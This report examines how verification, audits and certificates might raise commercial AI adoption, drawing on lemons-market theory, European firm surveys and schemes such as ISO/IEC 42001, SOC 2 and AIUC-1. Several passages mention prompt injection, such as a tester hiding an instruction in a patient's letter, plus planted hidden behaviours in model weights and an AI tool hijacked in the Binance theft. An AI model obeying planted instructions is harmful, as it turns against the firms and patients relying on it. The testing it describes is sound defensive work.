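# Verification and the Commercial Adoption of AI: Trust, Security and Access Across Borders

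## What buyers of AI cannot check, and why verification might help

Verification in AI means producing evidence that lets someone check a specific claim without having to trust whoever makes it. A seller might claim, for example, that a chatbot runs on the advertised model, or that nobody at a data centre can read a customer's files. Most firms and governments that buy AI cannot check such claims today. They rely on contracts, the seller's reputation and whatever the seller chooses to publish.

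Buyers are interested in verification because they want to know what they are getting. Governments are interested because they worry that thieves, criminals or rival states will get hold of frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the best performance of their time. Some governments restrict access as a result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, adds the condition that evidence be provided without compromising the system's security or the developer's proprietary information, which makes verification much harder.

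### The parties, and what each takes on trust

A developer trains the model and produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A cloud host supplies the computers, a deploying firm builds the model into its product or daily work, and an end user types in the questions. The supplier's government can forbid a sale abroad or order the supplier to hand over data, and the buyer's government can forbid the purchase. When a hospital buys a model to summarise patient notes, for example, the hospital is the deploying firm and its doctors are the end users. The patient is what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls a recipient, a person who experiences the system's action without any part in producing it.

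Real supply chains are more complicated than this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They stress that one organisation often holds several roles. A cloud provider, for example, may also train models and sell applications. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation, runs on the machines of a second and gets its guardrails and specialist knowledge from a third. None of the three necessarily sees the whole chain. Developers also lack information that their customers have, since they know how their models tend to fail but not what customers will do with them.

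Who has to trust whom depends largely on how the model reaches the buyer. When a model is sold over the internet, the developer or its cloud host keeps the weights, and the customer sends text and receives answers. A hospital using such a service sends its notes off-site. It must trust that the supplier does not keep them, that the model answering in November is the one it tested in spring, and that neither the supplier nor the supplier's government will cut off the service. The supplier has to trust less because it can watch the traffic, but it still relies on customers to say truthfully who they are and how they will use the answers.

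The weights may instead sit at a partner's site, such as a data centre that a local company runs in the buyer's country. The hospital must then trust the host with the notes, and the developer must trust it not to copy the weights. A hospital can also be its own host. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes a self-contained AI appliance on the user's premises. This keeps the notes at the hospital, but it also puts the developer's valuable weights on premises the developer does not control.

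Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) names two research organisations, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, among those that release complete models. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers does not have to show its notes to anyone, and no one can switch the model off. The hospital still has to trust how the developer made the model, because the weights do not reveal what data went into it or whether somebody planted a hidden behaviour. The developer gives up nearly all control, since it cannot recall the weights or stop a user from removing the safeguards.

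### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its example is used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so both sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality and then the price, so the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

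Akerlof's numerical example, converted here into dollars, shows how far this can go. Owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, evenly spread, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their car below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at any price *p*, because the cars on offer are worth *p*/2 on average to their owners and 3*p*/4 to buyers, which is always less than *p*. The market disappears, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a large part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated customers lose.

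In this model, the damage comes from a difference in what buyers and sellers know. If both are equally ignorant, trade goes ahead at a price that reflects their shared guess. AI developers know what data they used, which tests went badly and whether they store customers' text. Yet many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for the people who built them, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Verification can give buyers information that sellers have, but a hospital would also like to know some things that nobody knows.

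*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemons model to AI. It argues that buyers who cannot tell a careful developer from a less careful one making the same claims will discount both equally, so money spent on safety earns no premium. It cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among frontier developers, where careful companies spend more and less careful ones can make similar claims for less. The first paper advocates certification and the second auditing, and both argue mainly from theory. AI does sell despite this problem, and the lemons model fits best where a mistake is expensive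 and the buyer has no good way to notice it.

Good sellers don't simply publish the facts, though in theory they should. If quality is checkable and disclosure costs nothing, the best seller discloses, then the second-best does so to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons it tends to stall: sellers pick the flattering benchmarks, bury the others or make the product too complicated to compare. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add a legal reason. A developer that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids that exposure.

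Akerlof listed institutions that markets develop when buyers cannot check quality, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. AI already has brand names, and a hospital that buys only from the most famous developer is using the name as evidence of quality. That is reasonable enough, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Akerlof also warned that such institutions can concentrate power.

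### The odometer

An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a different remedy, which is to build the equivalent of a car's odometer into AI chips. It compares today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers. Once cars had them, the essay argues, sellers could prove how much a car had been used, and the market thrived. An odometer gives buyers an easy reading from the car itself, so they don't have to take the engine apart or trust the seller's word.

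American cars had odometers long before 1970, when Akerlof chose the used-car market to illustrate the problem, so the history is messier than the comparison suggests. According to the U.S. Code, the federal odometer law dates from 20 October 1972. In the chapter on odometers, Congress found that buyers "rely heavily on the odometer reading" to judge a car's condition and value, and banned tampering. Sellers of most newer cars must also write the mileage on the title when they transfer ownership.

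People still tamper with odometers. *Odometer Fraud*, by the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that Americans sell more than 450,000 vehicles a year with false readings, and NHTSA has put the cost to consumers at over $1 billion a year. Digital odometers made tampering harder to spot. In Claims Journal's *Odometer Fraud Sees 14% Jump in the Past Year* (2025), the vehicle-history company CARFAX estimates that 2.45 million cars on the road have rolled-back odometers. According to CARFAX, rollbacks are caught because garages and others now record a car's mileage more often, so a false reading conflicts with an earlier one. NHTSA tells buyers to compare the odometer reading with the title, the service records and the wear on the pedals.

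A criminal law, a paper trail and a staff of investigators help keep odometer readings reliable. An odometer also measures only distance, so a car with an accurate reading of 20,000 miles can still have bad brakes. An instrument for checking AI would presumably need similar support, and its readings would be similarly narrow.

### Five words for checking

This field's vocabulary is confusing, partly because engineers and standards bodies use the same words differently. Suppose the hospital's supplier claims that patient notes stay inside a protected area of the server, where even the cloud host's staff cannot read them.

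*Verification* is anything that produces evidence about that claim. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines it as confirming truthfulness through objective evidence, and applies it to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. The standard uses "validation" for claims about future use. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures what a system is like. For example, proof that last month's notes stayed private is verification, but the hospital still wouldn't know from it whether the summaries leave out drug allergies.

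*Assurance* means both the justified confidence the hospital gains and the industry that provides it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in that industry in Britain.

*Certification* is a formal statement by a third party that a product or organisation meets a published standard. The third party must be independent of the supplier and have no interest as a user. If the supplier signs the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. If the hospital's own technicians inspect the server, that is second-party work, because the hospital is a user. Certifiers may be incompetent, so accreditation provides a formal check of their competence. Britain has certificates for people who do AI assurance, but the UK government found that no organisation accredited by the national accreditation body issues one.

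An *audit* here means an independent examination of claims and practices using information that is not public. The auditor would read the server's configuration and access logs, and interview the staff who hold the passwords. Suppliers do not always cooperate, as they may fear for commercial secrets or, not knowing what the auditor needs, worry about sharing too much. The hospital's supplier may also have built its product on another company's frontier model. In that case, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of the supplier is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has been audited too.

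In the ISO/IEC standard, *attestation* covers any statement that something meets a requirement, including a certificate. Computer engineers use the word more narrowly, for a signed report from a machine stating which software it is running and in what configuration. The narrower meaning is the useful one for AI hardware. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, sets out the steps in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The machine, or attester, produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and the relying party then decides whether to deal with the machine. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a computer not known to be in a good state. A hospital could ask for such a report before sending each batch of records, whereas a certificate might be a year old. But the report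 only identifies the software, so somebody still has to examine that software and establish that it keeps the records private.

### The argument in four premises

The case for verification as a way to spread AI, which the IFP essay makes most directly, comes down to four premises:

1. Distrust and security concerns keep AI out of valuable uses.
2. Someone can produce credible evidence on the claims that matter.
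3. They can do it without exposing secrets.
4. Given the evidence, buyers would adopt more, or governments would restrict less.

If all four hold, the spread of AI use across firms, sectors and countries is compatible with security. Many people assume the two conflict, because broad access makes theft and misuse more likely. Tight restrictions, however, hold back innovation and leave power with those who already have access.

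Supporters of the first premise point to buyers who hesitate to use AI when the stakes are high. Brundage and colleagues observe that the law has not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI, so a hospital that adopts a model today may later be found negligent. The UK government treats assurance as a way to increase adoption and growth. Surveys are needed to establish how many buyers hold back because they lack trust, and how many because they lack money, skills or a good use for AI.

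On the second, the UN Scientific Advisory Board is cautiously encouraging. It lists several things that outsiders can verify now or could soon: how much computing power a developer uses and for what, where the chips are, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed its declared safety-testing procedures. The methods include human audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware, and legal protection for employees who speak up. The list leaves out a model's inner workings because the techniques for reading them are not yet reliable enough. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on which claims matter to the buyer. A government may care where a chip is, but the hospital cares about the allergies, so it needs a good test and proof that the tested model is the one it got.

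The third premise addresses a dilemma. The IFP essay points out that an auditor without a copy of the model cannot be sure that the results came from the right model or that nobody changed it afterwards, but giving the auditor a copy means handing over the developer's most valuable property. One solution is confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. After both sides have reviewed the code that will run, the developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test questions, and only the score comes out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some forms of this possible with recent chips, though probably not secure against every state. The second and third premises also have to hold for the same claims, because it doesn't help the hospital if the facts a supplier can prove discreetly are ones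 the hospital never worried about.

The fourth premise is about behaviour. Brundage and colleagues expect a shared audit to replace the inquiries that each buyer now makes alone, which would bring in firms without much technical expertise. Erlei and colleagues have some experimental evidence, which is mixed because information improved people's choice of AI more than it increased their use of it. Participants did three kinds of task, one of them spotting fake hotel reviews, and could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When they could see each system's accuracy score, they chose better systems, and the gain was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones, but they did not delegate more often. In another condition, participants saw everything relevant about each system's quality. They avoided the bad systems, yet delegated only about 58%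 of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. A hospital's purchasing committee may respond more strongly to a trusted certificate than volunteers in an online market game did to this information.

Governments are harder to predict because their motives differ. A government that restricts exports for fear of misuse has a reason to loosen those restrictions if it can confirm that no misuse is taking place, but one that wants to keep a rival's industry behind has no such reason, however good the evidence.

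## How much trust and security concerns hold back adoption

Surveys of firms only partly support the idea that distrust keeps AI out of valuable uses. Many firms worry about privacy, the law or wrong answers, but more lack people who know how to use AI, and most firms without AI have never considered it. The detailed figures are mainly European, and they are scarcest for banks, hospitals and armed forces, where trust probably matters most.

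### Four different worries

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes has four different worries. The notes could leak. The model could behave badly because it is unreliable or because an attacker has hijacked it, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The law might forbid this use or make the hospital liable for mistakes. The service could disappear after the hospital has come to depend on it.

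Verification would help with some of these concerns more than others. Good evidence that nobody at the data centre can read the notes would relieve much of the fear of leaks. Tests can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but they can't rule out a new kind of attack. Proof of careful checking might help a hospital in court, though it wouldn't settle what the law is. A foreign government could still stop allowing a model's sale, whatever the evidence about the model.

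The main surveys don't clearly separate the four concerns. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lets firms cite concerns about violating data protection and privacy. This option covers both the fear that data will leak and the fear of breaking EU data law, so a firm that trusts its supplier completely could still choose it. Eurostat has a separate option for unclear legal consequences, but none for unreliable answers. The European Central Bank (ECB) does ask about distrust of AI's results. Neither lists loss of supply as a reason, although the 2026 cut-off of access to Anthropic's models made it a practical concern.

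### One survey, three denominators

Eurostat's 2025 survey of firms with at least ten workers is the largest source on why firms don't use AI. It found that 20% of EU firms used at least one AI technology, up from 8% in 2023. Firms that had considered AI but did not use it could give several reasons. The AI Council at BCCI, which advises Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, took their answers directly from Eurostat's database. Its *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports that 70% of these firms cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection. Only 18% said that AI would not be useful to them. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) adds that 38% cited cost.

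Only 11.1% of the European firms surveyed had considered AI without adopting it. Out of every 1,000 firms, about 200 use AI, 690 have never considered it, and 110 have considered it but don't use it. About 60 of those 110 cite data protection, which is about 6% of all firms, not half.

Statistik Austria (2026), the Austrian statistical office, publishes the same Eurostat answers as shares of all firms without AI. The table shows these shares next to those calculated on the other two bases. The all-firms figure for expertise comes from the AI Council at BCCI, and the other all-firms figures are the first column multiplied by 11.1%.

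| Reason for not using AI (EU, 2025) | Share of firms that considered AI but don't use it | Share of all firms without AI | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | 70% | 10% | 8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | 8% | 6% |
| Data protection and privacy | 53% | 7% | 6% |
| Cost | 38% | 5% | 4% |
| Not useful | 18% | 3% | 2% |

Privacy matters more to bigger firms. Markeviciute, in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that 8% of all medium-sized firms and 9% of all large ones cite it as a reason for not using AI. Since 55% of large firms already use AI, that 9% is about a fifth of the large firms that don't. Large firms cite privacy nearly as often as a lack of expertise (10%).

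These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much verification could increase adoption. Suppose it removed every worry about privacy and the law, and nothing else changed. Of the 110 firms in every 1,000 that had considered AI and held back, about 78 lack expertise, which leaves about 33. If a lack of expertise is enough to stop a firm, at most those 33 could now adopt AI. That would add a sixth to the existing 200 users, and the true number would be smaller because some of the 33 have other problems, such as cost or incompatible software.

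The estimate may still be too low, because a firm that says it lacks expertise may partly mean that it can't judge suppliers' claims. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits to help such firms. If they are right, some of the 78 should be counted as held back by a lack of trust. An audit would not help a firm that needs someone to connect a model to its stock system, but Eurostat's single option for expertise covers both kinds of firm.

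Eurostat doesn't ask the 690 firms that have never considered AI why they haven't, so their reasons are less clear. Some may have dismissed AI as unsafe without giving it serious thought, but smaller studies suggest that most see no use for it. KMU Forschung Austria (2026), which studies small businesses, found that among Austrian information and consulting firms neither using AI nor planning to, 52% saw no relevance or application for it and 30% had not yet looked into it. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, IAW (2026), an economic research institute, found that firms with no plans for AI mainly cited a lack of applications, but also mentioned legal and data worries.

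These answers differ from Eurostat's, in which hardly any firms that have considered AI call it useless. This is probably because firms that see no use for AI rarely consider it. Verification would do little for those firms until someone shows them a use for AI.

### Firms that use AI, but only a little

Adoption counts don't show whether a firm that drafts emails with AI also keeps it away from customer files. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, captures some of this caution. The paper, published by the ECB, uses answers from about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. In December 2025, about 70% of the firms used AI in some way, but only 7% described their use as significant. The 70% is far above Eurostat's 20%, partly because it includes firms that are only experimenting. The paper also cites Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who found that about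 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used some form of AI.

The ECB asked both firms that did not use AI and those that used it rarely or moderately what barriers they faced. Lack of skills was again the most common answer, at 25%. Incompatible systems and concerns about data, privacy and ethics followed, at 19% each. Fewer firms said that AI was not useful to them (16%), that they distrusted its results (13%) or that its costs outweighed its benefits (9%). Trust is therefore one of several obstacles to deeper use. It is a fairly large one if concerns about data, privacy and ethics are combined with distrust of results, though some firms may have given both answers.

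The sectors most concerned about AI are also among its heaviest users. Firms in information technology and research are the most likely to worry about data, privacy and ethics (26%) and to distrust AI's results (23%). In accommodation and transport, where few firms use AI intensively, only 9% distrust the results. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that working with AI makes firms more aware of its problems. If so, some firms that report concerns in surveys may do so because they already use AI.

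Trust also varies with ownership. Only 1% of firms backed by venture capital distrust AI's results, compared with 19% of firms listed on a stock exchange. Ferrando and colleagues think this may be because listed firms face more scrutiny, so a faulty or biased answer would harm them more with regulators and the public. The most common complaint among venture-backed firms is that they can't find skilled people (39%).

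EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports a more recent poll of small, medium-sized and slightly larger firms, from the October 2026 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The poll covered AI together with "algorithmic management", software that helps managers allocate work or assess staff. Although 42% of the firms used such systems, 49% did not trust them with decisions about staff. People take the decisions in 90% of the firms, and only 2% of decisions are fully automatic.

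This is probably the best survey evidence that distrust limits what firms do with AI after they buy it. It doesn't show that better evidence about the systems would change their minds, because a manager may know exactly how accurate a system is and still believe that a person should decide whom to dismiss.

In the same poll, cost (50%), legal uncertainty (49%) and lack of expertise (48%) were almost level as barriers to wider use. Cost is near the top of this list but near the bottom of the ECB's, perhaps because the Eurobarometer's option was high investment costs, whereas the ECB's was that costs exceed the benefits. Small differences in ranking therefore mean little. The more solid finding is that legal uncertainty and data protection come somewhere near the top, usually behind skills.

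Many firms manage the risk of leaks through rules for staff rather than technical proof. In Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* (2026), 34% of Austrian firms that use AI had written rules for it. About nine in ten of these firms had rules covering data protection or the law, and as many had rules covering IT security. Such rules may be enough for a firm that can keep its sensitive data out of the model, but they are less useful to a hospital that wants its patient notes summarised.

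### Whether the worries are fading

Firms have adopted AI quickly, though much of the verification that advocates want is not in place. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, when it was 73% among large firms (Destatis, *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*, 2026). In Finland, the share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026).

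Firms that do not use AI give much the same reasons as before. Statistik Austria found these reasons unchanged even as the share of Austrian firms without AI fell from 90% in 2021 to 70% in 2025. Across the EU, among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, the share citing data protection rose from 49% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. The share citing legal uncertainty rose by one point, the share citing missing expertise barely changed, and the share calling AI useless fell by three points. Two years are too few to establish a trend. The group also changes each year as firms overcome their doubts and adopt AI, so those that remain may be more cautious.

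In their working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) avoid part of this problem by comparing whole industries. The paper, written for the Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, covers 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They sort the reasons in Eurostat's survey into three groups: legal, ethical, privacy and security concerns; "mismatch", which covers missing expertise, missing data, incompatible technology and a lack of usefulness; and cost. They then estimate how strongly each group is associated with low adoption, after controlling for lasting differences between countries and industries and for changes common to a given year.

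Mismatch had the strongest negative link with adoption, and its importance grew over the period, while the importance of cost and of legal, ethical and privacy concerns declined. That decline is consistent with the rise in firms citing data protection, because a worry can become more common among firms that don't use AI while explaining less of the difference in adoption between industries.

This evidence counts against the first premise, though it is weaker than it looks. Cette and colleagues call the change over time "suggestive" and warn that cause may run the other way, as firms that start using AI discover how few skilled people they have. Complaints about a lack of expertise would then be a result of adoption rather than a sign of what holds it back. An industry's complaints about privacy could have a similar origin, given what the ECB found among technology firms.

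### What people say and what they do

The gap between stated worries and behaviour is widest among individuals. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly all of whom must rely on the company's own account of what happens to the text they type. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that 39% of EU citizens named privacy or data protection as a barrier to using generative AI tools more. In the same 2026 poll, 69% of existing users said their use had grown over the past year.

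Privacy is much less common as the main reason people give for not using AI tools at all. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 64% of non-users said they didn't feel the need, 14% were unsure how to use them and only 7% named privacy or security. The 39% and 7% figures are compatible because they come from different questions. Many people would like more privacy, but few refuse to use AI without it.

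Firms also adopt AI despite trust and security concerns. Among the Austrian information and consulting firms, 46% named data protection as a problem in using AI and 39% named legal uncertainty, yet the share using AI rose from 19% to 44% in two years. American companies have adopted cheap Chinese models that two congressional committee chairmen regard as a security risk.

The number of AI users doesn't measure how people use AI, so it misses the uses they have ruled out. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe but would never show it a medical record counts as one user, and so does a bank that allows AI only in its marketing department. Economists tend to trust what people do over what they say, because ticking a survey box marked "privacy" takes no effort. On that view, verification would make many existing users more comfortable without adding many new ones, but a count of new users would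 not include new uses by existing ones.

Supporters of verification can also point out that few buyers have had the choice between an ordinary AI service and an otherwise identical one with proof of privacy. Buyers' current behaviour shows that they prefer unverified AI to no AI, but not what they would pay for proof of privacy or what else they would do with AI if they had that proof.

### Where the stakes are high

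The strongest objection to all these figures is that trust matters most in uses where a mistake or a leak would be very harmful. A company can accept an occasional error in a draft email more easily than one in a drug dose, a large payment or a military target. If a modest number of such high-stakes uses account for much of AI's potential value, a worry that stops only 6% of firms may still block a lot of that value, because the figure gives a bakery the same weight as an aircraft maker.

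The official surveys are badly suited to testing this. Eurostat's figures leave out banks, insurers, hospitals, public administration and the armed forces, and include arms makers only as manufacturers. The ECB's paper covers health care, but only as part of a broad group of services that also contains estate agents, schools and sports clubs. The main obstacles in that group are a lack of skills and concerns about data, privacy and ethics, which is consistent with the reply but is very weak evidence about hospitals.

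Evidence from other sectors is suggestive but not conclusive. Large firms cite privacy more often than small ones, listed firms are warier of AI's results than venture-backed ones, and about half of smaller firms refuse to trust AI with decisions about staff. In each case, firms are more cautious where a mistake would probably do more harm. However, the differences are moderate, and none of these surveys measures the value of what the firms decided not to do.

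*Making AI work for Europe* (Decastro and Bransden, 2026), a report Google commissioned from the research firm Ipsos, draws on about 70 studies and 15 expert interviews. It describes six questions that a person has to answer before adopting AI, about its relevance, value, risks, rules, trustworthiness and the skills it requires. An unfavourable answer to any one of them may be enough to stop adoption, so even a firm with a clear use for AI may decide against it because of worries about security, privacy or the quality of the output.

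If adoption works like this, the order in which obstacles disappear matters. Better evidence of privacy doesn't help a firm that has no use for AI, and does little for one that has nobody to install it. But that evidence could be the only thing missing for a bank with a clear use, a budget and a team of engineers. As more firms acquire skills, more of them should be like the bank, and trust would then become a more important obstacle than it is today. The ECB's comparison of countries gives this prediction limited support. Concern about data, privacy and ethics is higher in countries with middling adoption (21%) than in those with the lowest (16%), but it is only 18% where adoption is highest.

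People who hesitate to use AI for high-stakes work have good reasons. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element in the attack.

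A firm that reads about this theft may well decide to keep AI away from its payment systems. Verification may not reassure it, because neither a certificate nor a signed report from the hardware would necessarily stop an attacker from misusing genuine software through the access its owner had given it. To prevent that, a firm also has to limit what the tool may do and monitor what it does.

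## Certificates, insurance and their effect on buyers

A firm that worries an AI tool could be hijacked, but has nobody who can test it, can ask the seller for a certificate, which several schemes now offer. One company certifies AI agents (systems that use software tools and act on their own) and also sells insurance against their mistakes. A certificate is good evidence only if few bad products can get one, and it increases AI adoption only if buyers act on it. Experiments so far show little sign that ordinary users act on certificates.

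### From standard to certificate

Certification starts with a standard, a published list of requirements. Suppose the company behind the hospital's note summariser wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It hires an assessor, such as the British company BSI. The hospital can't judge whether the assessor is competent, so a national accreditation body does that. American, Dutch and British bodies have accredited BSI for this standard. The system is still young. According to Sensiba, an American assessor, the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024.

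The supplier and the assessor then agree on the scope, which is the set of products, teams and sites the certificate will cover. Buyers easily overlook this step. A supplier could certify the team that makes its appointment chatbot, leave out the note summariser and still truthfully advertise a certificate.

Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the audit's two stages. The assessor reviews the supplier's documents and the design of its system for managing AI, then checks whether the system works in practice. A supplier that passes gets a certificate valid for three years. The assessor returns every year for a "surveillance" audit, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the supplier doesn't fix serious problems. A hospital with an old copy on file may not hear about a withdrawal, so it should check with the assessor before renewing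 the supplier's contract.

### What four schemes cover

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to control its AI work. An auditor would ask the hospital's supplier who is responsible for AI risks, how it assesses them and what it does after an incident. The standard sets no maximum error rate for summaries. Sensiba, which sells these audits, points out that they don't measure whether an agent's safeguards work.

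SOC 2 covers a company's security controls, such as who can open customer files. Licensed accountants use its criteria to assess controls over information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The accountant writes a report with an opinion, so SOC 2 isn't strictly a certificate, although vendors often advertise it as one. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a "Type 2" report covers how well they worked over a period of months. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, is revising its criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

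FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services that federal agencies use. An independent assessor tests the service against security requirements, which are stricter where a breach would do more harm. Other agencies can then reuse the results, and monitoring continues after authorisation. An agency can use the results to judge whether the service is safe for government data, but not whether an AI model running there gives correct answers.

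AIUC-1 is the only one of the four written for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The standard has more than 50 controls, which cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

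*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how a supplier gets this certificate. Sigman works for Schellman, which audits for the scheme. AIUC looks for gaps in the supplier's safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the agent for problems such as made-up answers, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and obedience to instructions an attacker has planted. For example, a tester could hide an instruction in a patient's letter and see whether the hospital's summariser follows it. An auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

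| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | An accredited assessor | Audit every year, new certificate after three |
| SOC 2 | Controls over a company's information systems | A licensed accountant | A new report, usually every year |
| FedRAMP | Security of a cloud service for US agencies | An independent assessor, then the government | Continuous monitoring |
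| AIUC-1 | Safeguards and behaviour of a particular agent | AIUC runs the tests, an auditor reviews the evidence | Tests every three months, new audit after a year |

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), it combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. It should therefore give a buyer evidence about both the company's security and the agent's behaviour. The partnership also links AIUC-1, a start-up's standard, to an established profession.

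Sellers have taken an interest in AIUC-1. KPMG announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. In November, the finance-software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" with the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first in such a narrow category suggests that few of its competitors are certified yet.

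### How good a certificate has to be

Whether a certificate should change a buyer's mind depends mostly on how many unsound products get one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hospital gains $1 million if the summariser is sound and loses $9 million if it is not. If *p* is the probability that it is sound, the hospital's expected gain in millions of dollars is *p* − 9(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is above 90%, so the hospital should buy only if it is more confident than that.

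Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 products on the market are sound. A certifier tests all 1,000 and passes 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. It therefore certifies 570 sound products and 80 unsound ones. Only about 88% of the certified products are sound, so the hospital still shouldn't buy one.

| Certificate | Sound products certified | Unsound products certified | Confidence in a certified product |
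|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% |
| Passes 95% of sound, 20% of unsound | 570 | 80 | 88% |
| Passes 100% of sound, 20% of unsound | 600 | 80 | 88% |
| Passes 95% of sound, 5% of unsound | 570 | 20 | 97% |

Wrongly failing fewer good suppliers hardly helps the hospital, as the third row shows. Cutting false passes to 5% raises its confidence to 97%, which is more than it needs. A false-pass rate of about 16% would give it just enough. Confidence also depends on how many products are sound to begin with. If 70% were, even the weaker certificate would give 92% confidence.

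The weaker certificate changes the decision only for buyers who need between 60% and 88% confidence. Buyers who need less would have bought the product without it, and those who need more still won't buy it.

A certificate can reduce sales. Of the 350 products that fail the weaker test, only 30 (about 9%) are sound. A buyer who needs 50% confidence would have accepted any of the 1,000 products before the test, but should now refuse those 350. Better information may therefore improve what people buy without increasing how much they buy, as Erlei and colleagues found in an experiment on delegating decisions to AI.

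A real hospital rarely knows the false-pass rate. To estimate it, someone would have to follow certified products long enough to count the ones that turned out to be unsound.

### How unsound products get through

Suppliers usually choose and pay their own assessors. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, which may discourage them from examining suppliers too closely. AIUC has a further conflict of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

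AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since the company loses money when a certified agent causes damage. This is a sensible argument, and an ordinary assessor has no such stake. The argument's strength depends on how many certified suppliers buy AIUC's insurance and how much of each loss AIUC bears itself.

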